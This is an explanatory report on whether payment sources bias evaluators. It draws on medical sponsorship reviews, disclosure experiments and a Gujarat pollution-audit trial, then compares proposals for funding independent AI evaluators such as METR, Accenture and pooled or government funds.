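Medicine has far better data because most clinical trial reports name their funders, and many trials are similar enough to combine. The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together these papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

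The main results are risk ratios. A ratio of 1 would mean that an outcome was equally common in both groups.

| Outcome | Papers | Risk ratio for company-sponsored studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the sponsor's product | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
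| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 60 of every 100 independently sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 company-sponsored studies did too. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The harms figure is compatible with no effect or with a large effect in either direction.

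These comparisons are observational, because nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random. A company might pay for a large trial only after early results looked promising, while a public funder tested less certain treatments. The company's trials would then succeed more often even if everyone was honest. But a company could also test its drug against a weak competitor, or leave disappointing trials unpublished. The risk ratio does not separate these explanations. The reviewers wrote that company sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is a stronger causal claim than this kind of comparison can establish by itself.

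Careless methods don't seem to explain the difference. Company-sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard measures of quality, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Checking only whether a trial followed good procedures would therefore miss whatever caused the difference. This is a reason not to treat an AI evaluator's sound test method as proof that funding had no influence.

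The disagreement between results and conclusions is harder to attribute to companies picking promising drugs, because a good drug shouldn't make authors describe its results less faithfully. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that animal studies without industry money measured larger benefits from these cholesterol drugs. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 of the others. The difference in conclusions could just about be chance. Still, it suggests that readers of an AI evaluation should compare its summary with its numbers, particularly when the numbers leave as much room for judgement as METR's estimates of Anthropic's progress did.

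A company's share of the funding may also matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 prominent industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Results were also favourable in 92% of trials with at least one industry author, compared with 79% of those without. This is some support for limiting dependence on one funder, but companies may well choose to pay alone for the trials they are most confident about.

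A fee from the company being tested, such as Anthropic's payments to Accenture, is the AI arrangement most like a sponsored drug trial. But drug companies often design their own trials and employ some of the authors, while AI evaluators usually design their own tests. AI companies' power comes more from controlling access to their models. A "favourable" result is also easier to define in a drug trial, where the drug either beats a placebo or doesn't. It is reasonable to expect fees to push AI evaluations in the company's favour, but there is no good basis for assuming that the effect is as large as 27%.

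### Whether disclosing a conflict reduces bias

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate estimates. They got advice from other volunteers who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when the estimates were high. The experimenters disclosed the second incentive to only some of the estimators.

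Advisers who profited from high estimates suggested higher values, and they exaggerated even more when the estimators knew about the conflict of interest. Those estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough. In a hypothetical example, a jar holds $20, and a conflicted adviser suggests $24 if the conflict is secret but $28 if it is disclosed. An estimator who knows about the conflict and subtracts $2 for bias guesses $26, which is further from the truth than the $24 they would have accepted without disclosure.

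The researchers gave two explanations. Disclosure may make advisers feel morally free to exaggerate because they have given fair warning. Advisers may also exaggerate to offset how much they expect the listener to discount their advice. Similarly, an AI evaluator that discloses free tokens from a company and expects readers to distrust its reassuring conclusion might state that conclusion more confidently than the evidence supports.

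This experiment bears most directly on conflict notes in evaluation reports, but the two settings differ greatly. The advisers were playing a short game with strangers, while an evaluator publishes under its own name, wants readers to trust its future reports, and has critics like Gyges who read its disclosures closely. An evaluator's readers also include regulators and rival companies, who may be better at discounting for a conflict than volunteers guessing about coins. The finding is a good reason to doubt that a conflict note makes a report safe to rely on, but it is a poor argument for keeping conflicts secret, because the advisers without a conflict gave the least biased advice.

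Those advisers couldn't choose their incentives, whereas evaluators often can. Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014) reports three experiments with real money. When the advisers could avoid a conflict of interest, requiring them to disclose it led more of them to avoid it. Voluntary disclosure had a similar effect, apparently because advisers disliked looking biased and wanted to be able to report that they had no conflict. METR's statement that it has not accepted funding from AI companies is a declaration of this kind.

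The two papers are compatible. Disclosure seems to work better as a deterrent than as a warning, so it should help most with conflicts that an evaluator can decline, such as a consulting contract or a gift from a company's employee. It should help much less with ties that an evaluator can't easily avoid, such as having hired people who used to work at OpenAI. By the same reasoning, a disclosure form like AEF-1 can deter only the conflicts that evaluators expect it to cover.

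Avoiding a conflict of interest can cost an AI evaluator far more than it costs an adviser in an experiment, who gives up only a small bonus. Transluce relies heavily on gifts from AI companies' employees, and it chose to disclose them rather than decline them. One would expect that choice when declining the money would be very expensive, so it doesn't show that the disclosure rule failed. But it does suggest that disclosure alone won't persuade many evaluators to refuse a large part of their income.

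### How often researchers disclose when nobody checks

In these experiments, researchers controlled what the listeners knew, but outside the laboratory, disclosure usually depends on people reporting their own ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined how well self-reporting works in a field whose researchers, like AI evaluators, depend on companies for access. Bak-Coleman later made the critique of AEF-1.

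The team examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. For each author, it searched public records for funding from, employment by or collaboration with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years. About 49% of the papers had such a tie, but only 20% revealed a link to industry anywhere in the text. The team found a tie in 42% of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests.

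Some of these omissions are less serious than they sound, because the definition includes having worked on a paper with a company's employee, and a tie to Google counts even if the paper is about X. The team distinguishes these "disclosable ties" from competing interests. But the true number of ties is probably higher. When the team checked journal editors' CVs, public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

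A third of the papers with an academic editor also had one with a recent industry tie, and none of the published papers disclosed it. AI evaluators mostly publish on their own websites and have no journal editors, but people who review a draft or sit on an evaluator's board can also influence the text of its reports. The conflict statements in METR's reports are already more detailed than those in most of these papers, but a "No" on a disclosure form isn't good evidence that no tie exists unless someone other than the evaluator has looked for one.

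### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Much of the evidence from medicine concerns researchers paid by a company. Auditors are closer to AI evaluators in one respect, because their job is to check someone else's claims. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. This is consistent with agencies favoring valuable clients, but the result is also observational.

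Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan then ran a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had been required to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who sent the report to both the factory and the state regulator. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. An auditor could work for the same factory for only three years in a row, needed a new certificate every two years, and could lose it for a false report.

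The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. Taking proper samples at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers kept the ordinary system for 240 of them and changed four things for the other 233:

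1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the auditor's measurements, typically within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

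Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also took measurements at factories in the ordinary system, so that the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups. The ordinary audits were often false. For particulates, one of the main air pollutants, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit, and 73% of their readings fell just below it. The engineers found only 19% of readings in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

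Across all the pollutants, ordinary audits showed compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the engineers' measurements did. Auditors reported much more honestly under the new system, and the gap fell to about five points.

Factories in the new system also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, mostly because the dirtiest factories improved. A few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary system account for part of that estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

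The improvement does not seem to come simply from the new system attracting better auditors. Fifteen firms worked under both systems in the second year, and nine had done so in the first. Firms that worked under both reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories in the new system. They evidently could report honestly and did so when the incentives changed. The researchers' stricter comparison, which matches each report with the engineers' measurement, shows a difference in the same direction for these firms but is too imprecise to rule out chance.

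Researchers might eventually be able to make a similar comparison for AI by comparing SecureBio's paid and unpaid assessments, since SecureBio discloses which ones it took funding for. The evidence would be much weaker than Gujarat's because SecureBio doesn't choose at random which companies to charge.

### Why the trial can't isolate the effect of pay

Every factory in the new system got all the changes at once, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool. The researchers say they had too few factories to test each part separately. They also expected the parts to depend on one another. If a central pool paid auditors but factories still chose them, lenient auditors would still attract more business. If auditors were assigned but nobody repeated their measurements, a factory could bribe its auditor with little risk. And an auditor whose fee didn't cover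 the cost of sampling would have a reason to skip it, whoever paid.

The trial changed auditors' pay in three ways. The money came from a different source, the average fee was nearly double what factories in the ordinary system paid, and accurate auditors later earned more than inaccurate ones. A fee of 45,000 rupees paid by the factory itself might have improved the audits somewhat, but no group in the trial was paid that way.

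There is some evidence about individual parts of the new system, although it doesn't come from random assignment. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the ordinary system, at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began. Auditors also reported more accurately at factories in the ordinary system if engineers had recently checked their work, perhaps because they realised they might be checked there too. This is the only evidence about separate parts, and it suggests that checking the work and rewarding accuracy help, but it is of little use for judging whether the source of the money matters.

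The trial is the best available evidence for paying AI evaluators from a central pool, but a pool would copy only one of the trial's four changes. Who chooses the evaluator might matter more. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that AI companies currently either invite evaluators or commission and pay them, and control the terms in both cases. If Anthropic paid into a fund but could still choose between METR and Accenture, each would still have a reason to be more agreeable than the other.

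The repeated measurements would be the hardest part to copy. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant, and a second team could rerun a benchmark and find that a score was too high. But nobody can measure the true probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, so an evaluator's pay cannot depend on estimating it correctly. Two teams might disagree about such a risk because the evidence is poor, and a bonus for matching the second team could teach evaluators to give conventional answers.

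Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of fairly similar factories, while AI has a few frontier companies and a few evaluators with different specialities, so random assignment might send a biosecurity team to investigate scheming. The Indian regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, and had disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of these factories in the year before the trial, so an accurate report had consequences that most AI evaluations lack. The ordinary audits in Gujarat were also so bad that they left a lot of room for improvement. No one has shown that AI evaluators invent measurements, so the same reforms would probably have a smaller effect on them.

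### Money from foundations that own shares

None of these studies tests whether an evaluator is biased when its donor's foundation owns shares in the company being evaluated. Most would classify the donor's money as independent. The Cochrane review, for example, compared company-sponsored studies with studies with other sponsors, so a trial funded by a foundation with a large stake in the drug's manufacturer would normally count as independent. If such foundations bias results, the review slightly understates the total effect of financial interests.

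Research on conflicts of interest in computer science also overlooks donors' financial interests. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) classifies authors by where they work, and counts universities and nonprofits as outside industry. An OpenAI researcher would therefore count as having an industry tie, but a METR researcher would not, even if METR's donors owned shares in AI companies.

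The findings on company sponsors don't automatically apply to these donors, because drug companies often help design the tests and these donors usually don't. The Gujarat auditors were also in a very different position, since a factory that disliked a report could replace its auditor the next year.

The most relevant evidence may be about which topics get studied. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the social media papers into five topics and found that industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. They couldn't show that company money caused this, because companies might have funded people who already preferred to study why misinformation gets shared. But a donor with Anthropic shares could similarly influence which topics get studied by funding evaluators who study how criminals misuse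 AI models rather than how Anthropic trains its models, even if every report those evaluators published was accurate.

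## Rules and proposals on who may pay an evaluator

Governments in Europe and the United States have begun to decide which evaluators count as independent. So far they have mostly addressed an evaluator's relationship with the company it tests, and have published little guidance on employees' gifts or donors who own shares. Meanwhile, AI companies and evaluators have agreed on payment among themselves, and researchers have proposed several ways to stop companies from choosing their own evaluators.

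### What the EU expects

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models, meaning risks of serious, large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that the code outlines when a company needs an independent assessment.

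Deciding which assessors are independent enough is harder. The AI Office, which checks whether companies comply with these parts of the Act, wants to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at a workshop with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published a report on the workshop that October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free from the "managerial, financial or operational influence" of the provider, the company that supplies the model.

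This condition is broader than AEF-1's ban on financial control, because a company can influence an evaluator that it doesn't control. It would presumably cover a fee that made up 60% of an evaluator's income, while one that made up 2% might hardly matter. A score suits such cases better than a yes-or-no checklist, because the AI Office could lower it according to how dependent the evaluator is.

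Gifts from a company's engineers are harder to classify because the engineers aren't the provider. The same is true of a grant from a foundation that owns the provider's shares. The European Commission's summary of the workshop mentions neither case. It says that participants commented on the criteria for financial independence and that the AI Office may change its views as the field develops, so the office could still cover both.

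The AI Office also pays METR and Transluce, two evaluators it might score, for contract work. A rival evaluator with a low score could fairly complain of favoritism, though the contracts give the office no obvious reason to go easy on an AI company. The office could avoid the problem by having someone else score its contractors.

### US commitments and laws

The main federal commitment in the United States is voluntary. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators", as Anthropic describes it.

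The accord seems to allow fees, since auditors normally charge for their work. Unless it defines "independent" more strictly than Anthropic's description suggests, a company could meet the pledge by using an auditor that gets most of its income from that company. The description doesn't mention employees' gifts or donors' holdings.

Using an evaluator that takes no fee may also satisfy the pledge. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, as fulfilling its commitments under the accord.

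Kalkar and colleagues see the accord as self-regulation and compare it with the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. An AI company that picks its own auditor can shop around in the same way, though it has fewer auditors to choose from.

Several states have gone further than the federal government, according to Kalkar and colleagues:

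- California's SB 813, one of the two laws that Newsom signed in September, lets organisations earn a state designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods. It doesn't require any developer to use them.
- Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028.
- Connecticut has set up a pilot in which the state can select up to five evaluators.
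- An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for organisations that show they are independent of the AI industry.

Illinois will guarantee demand for audits. If developers choose and pay the auditors, as companies usually do for financial audits, that demand could encourage the kind of shopping around for favourable results that corrupted credit ratings. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would at least restrict developers' choice by requiring an assessment every six months from an organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce.

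Ohio's wording could matter most for employees' gifts, because "the AI industry" is broader than "the company under test". A regulator might reasonably ask whether Transluce is independent of the industry when employees of Anthropic and OpenAI supplied 38% of its revenue in 2025. The wording might also cover a foundation whose wealth is mostly Anthropic shares, but only if a regulator interpreted it broadly.

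### Who pays for the embedded evaluations

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity to evaluate AI. That figure doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay for any particular assessment.

Money also flows from evaluators to developers. Stanciuc reported that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A consultancy that uses Claude in its own work, and perhaps recommends it to clients, has some reason to want the model to look safe. But a large customer also has a reason to find dangerous faults before they affect its business, and Anthropic would risk more by offending it than by offending a small nonprofit.

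METR accepts no compensation for any of its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, so its donors pay its staff while they work inside Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the team with equipment and workspace. These are in-kind support, like METR's free tokens, but they seem unlikely to lead anyone to soften a report.

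Anthropic also works with SecureBio, whose disclosure policy means that its public reports should show whether Anthropic paid.

METR's refusal of compensation applies to its work at OpenAI as well. It is less clear what OpenAI pays the other three organisations, and their usual practices are only a rough guide:

- Apollo Research generally asks clients for fair market value. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months. At an assumed rate of $40,000 per person-month, the work would cost $960,000.
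- Transluce may accept fees, and would require OpenAI to disclose any payment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a much shorter project, lasting six weeks.
- Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo plans two reports on the project and could use that right to state in each whether OpenAI paid and how much.

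A possible sale of Goodfire to OpenAI may be a bigger concern than the fee. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is good evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But its owners now know roughly what OpenAI might pay, and a harsh assessment could make another offer less likely.

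The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually makes people wait before moving between an overseer and the company it oversees. Such a rule could help in cases like that of the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, but it wouldn't reduce an evaluator's dependence on fees.

### What the evaluators asked for

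More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published on 18 September 2026, the same day as the Accenture announcement. The signatories reject any payment or reward that depends on the evaluator's findings. They also oppose "other significant commercial business" between evaluators and the companies that host them. Accenture appears not to meet this condition because it uses Claude Code.

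They don't ask evaluators to refuse all company money. Steinhardt of Transluce and Gleave of FAR.AI both signed in a personal capacity, and their organisations accept fees from AI developers, which a total ban would have prohibited. That is a reason for some suspicion about the omission, but there is also a decent argument for it, because an evaluator that can't charge companies has to rely more on donors, and several of the largest donors in this field own shares in AI companies.

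The signatories also want protection for evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions, including funding mechanisms that give them confidence they will remain funded. This is much more demanding than a ban on results-based pay. A company could pay an evaluator $1 million whatever it finds, dislike the report, and give the next year's contract to someone else. The evaluator's future income would then depend on its findings even though the original payment didn't. The letter doesn't specify a mechanism to prevent this. A three-year contract paid in advance would help until renewal approached.

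The table compares how far each set of conditions covers the three kinds of money. It includes Anthropic's criteria, which bar evaluators from holding equity in Anthropic or depending on it financially.

| Conditions | Fees from the company under test | Gifts from its employees | Donors who own its shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office's planned scoring | Covered by the condition on financial influence | Not mentioned in the Commission's summary | Not mentioned in the Commission's summary |
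| White House Accord | Apparently allowed | Not mentioned in Anthropic's description | Not mentioned in Anthropic's description |
| Evaluators' open letter | Allowed if they don't depend on the findings | Only a general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts | Only a general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts |
| Anthropic's criteria | Allowed if the evaluator isn't financially dependent | No specific rule | The equity rule covers evaluators, not their donors |

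Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) suggest a more practical test in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, which is whether a provider can withdraw an evaluator's resources at will. They treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for its term, and credits from a provider as only partly under its control. By this test, a two-year grant from a foundation with Anthropic shares is safer than free credits from Anthropic. The test barely covers renewal, though, and an evaluator in the last months of a grant may feel very dependent on its funder.

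The same researchers looked at twelve African AI evaluation projects. They found that teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, funding or model access were at most partly independent. Paying evaluators' salaries from a new source would therefore solve only part of the problem if they still relied on companies for tokens.

### A common fund that companies join voluntarily

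Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025 that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The largest companies' capital spending then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. A large US company pays roughly that much for its financial audit. Philanthropists could also contribute to the fund.

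An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly so that rivals could pool their money without breaking competition law. Assessors would rotate after a set period so that none became too attached to one company. The Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding its AI Safety Fund.

Under this plan, no single company could choose its assessor or cancel the assessor's fee, but any company could stop contributing to the fund. If five companies paid an average of $30 million a year, the fund's annual budget would be $150 million. A company that paid $50 million of that could remove a third of the budget by leaving, and the administrators would know this when they chose its assessor.

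This is the main objection to a voluntary fund. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, offers a partial answer. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years. Meta can't take that money back if it dislikes the board's decisions, but the board relies on Meta for further payments, so the trust only postpones the problem. An AI fund with several contributors would be more secure than a board with one, particularly if each company paid several years in advance.

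Bak-Coleman asks whether putting a charity between evaluators and the companies they evaluate is enough to remove any meaningful influence. The question was about billionaires' philanthropy, but it applies equally to a common fund. A nonprofit in the middle helps only if the people who supply the money can't influence its decisions or easily stop paying.

### A fund that companies must pay into

Kalkar and colleagues would remove the companies' power to leave by making contributions a legal duty. Their design works as follows:

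1. Companies pay an evaluation fee in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how complex their models are to assess.
2. A fund administrator, in whose governance neither companies nor evaluators have a role, collects the money. A public body approves its budget and fees.
3. Evaluators bid for each assessment by submitting a plan. A committee with fixed terms first rejects bids that are technically inadequate, and compares costs only among the rest.
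4. The company can challenge the committee's choice because of a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but can't choose a replacement.
5. The administrator pays as the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work. The evaluator earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

The fund would also keep a reserve to pay for repeat assessments, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. This is one of the best parts of the plan, since a second team could check a suspiciously lenient report without first finding a donor.

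The precedents support compulsory fees more strongly than central assignment. US public companies must fund the board that oversees their auditors, but they choose the auditors themselves. Drug companies pay fees towards the US regulator's review of their products, but they usually run the clinical trials that the regulator reviews. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority comes closer to central assignment, because it can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. The Gujarat audit trial also gives some support to central assignment, which it combined with central payment.

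The most serious objection is that one administrator would hold enormous power over a small field. An evaluator that offends OpenAI today can still work with Anthropic, but under the plan, one that offended the administrator might get no assessments. To limit this power, the plan would have a separate body decide which evaluators qualify and require the committee to follow published rules. Committee members would have to disclose conflicts of interest and withdraw where necessary. Evaluators could also keep their private donors as a fallback.

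Kalkar and colleagues concede that many of the necessary institutions don't exist yet. A compulsory fund also needs a law, while companies could start a voluntary one next month.

### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that falls between the two kinds of fund. It would accredit private auditors, assign them to audits and oversee their work. Fees from companies that opted in would finance the system, and some of the support would help new auditing firms enter the market.

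Under an opt-in system, only companies that joined would lose the power to choose a lenient auditor, and companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to stay out. The system could still work if customers, insurers or government buyers insisted on its audits, because companies that stayed out would then lose business.

Political interference is probably the bigger worry. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, acknowledge that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies and expect more partisan influence on those agencies. An administration that favoured a company could pressure the officials who assign its auditors. In response, Garcia and Siegel Singh propose leaving the technical work to private auditors and having Congress give the government a supervisory role. That would make it harder for officials to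 rewrite findings, but officials who control accreditation and assignments could still influence which auditors make them.

### Government funding

A government could also pay evaluators from taxes, as the EU AI Office already does for some of METR's and Transluce's work. A public agency would choose the evaluator. AI companies could not cut the budget directly, but ministers or legislators could, so this funding is most secure for work that the current government wants. An evaluator might lose its contract if its findings embarrassed a government that was promoting its national AI industry.

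Contracts that last beyond the next election, or income from more than one government, would reduce this risk. Another option is to mix public and private money. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. According to Kalkar and colleagues, separate committees oversee and review the institute's research independently of both sponsors. Neither sponsor can easily dictate a result, though the withdrawal of either would presumably do the institute great damage.

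Taxpayers may also object to paying for tests of products that make other people rich. Supporters could reply that the public benefits from the findings, but recovering the cost from the companies through a fee would be simpler. Government funding would then closely resemble the compulsory fund.

Anthropic says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. According to EconoTimes, it aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. The key detail will be whether Anthropic would accept a system that it couldn't leave and that didn't let it choose its evaluator.

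| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can cut off the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, with Accenture also investing | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| METR at Anthropic and OpenAI | METR's donors, with free tokens from companies | The company, if METR agrees | Donors, while companies can stop the tokens |
| Voluntary common fund | Companies, perhaps with philanthropists | The fund | Any contributor, for its own share |
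| Compulsory fund | Companies, by law | The fund's committee | Legislators, or the fund's overseers |
| Federal clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | The clearinghouse | Companies by leaving, or the government |
| Government funding | Taxpayers | A public agency | The government |

### Donors' shares under a new system

An evaluator could take money from any of these sources and still accept a large grant from a foundation that owned Anthropic shares. A fund or clearinghouse could deal with this much better than the evaluator could. It could require every applicant to name its largest donors and get a statement of their direct stakes in AI companies, then assign the applicant to a company in which those donors had no stake. Donors who refused would cause their own grantees to lose work, so they would have a stronger reason to answer than if the evaluator had asked on its own.

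If companies had to finance such a fund, METR would find it hard to take the fund's money and still say without qualification that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. METR could argue that a compulsory fee is more like a tax than a payment from the company, which would be fairly convincing if companies had no say in how the fund spent the money. The argument would be much weaker if the fund were voluntary and OpenAI could leave it after a bad report.
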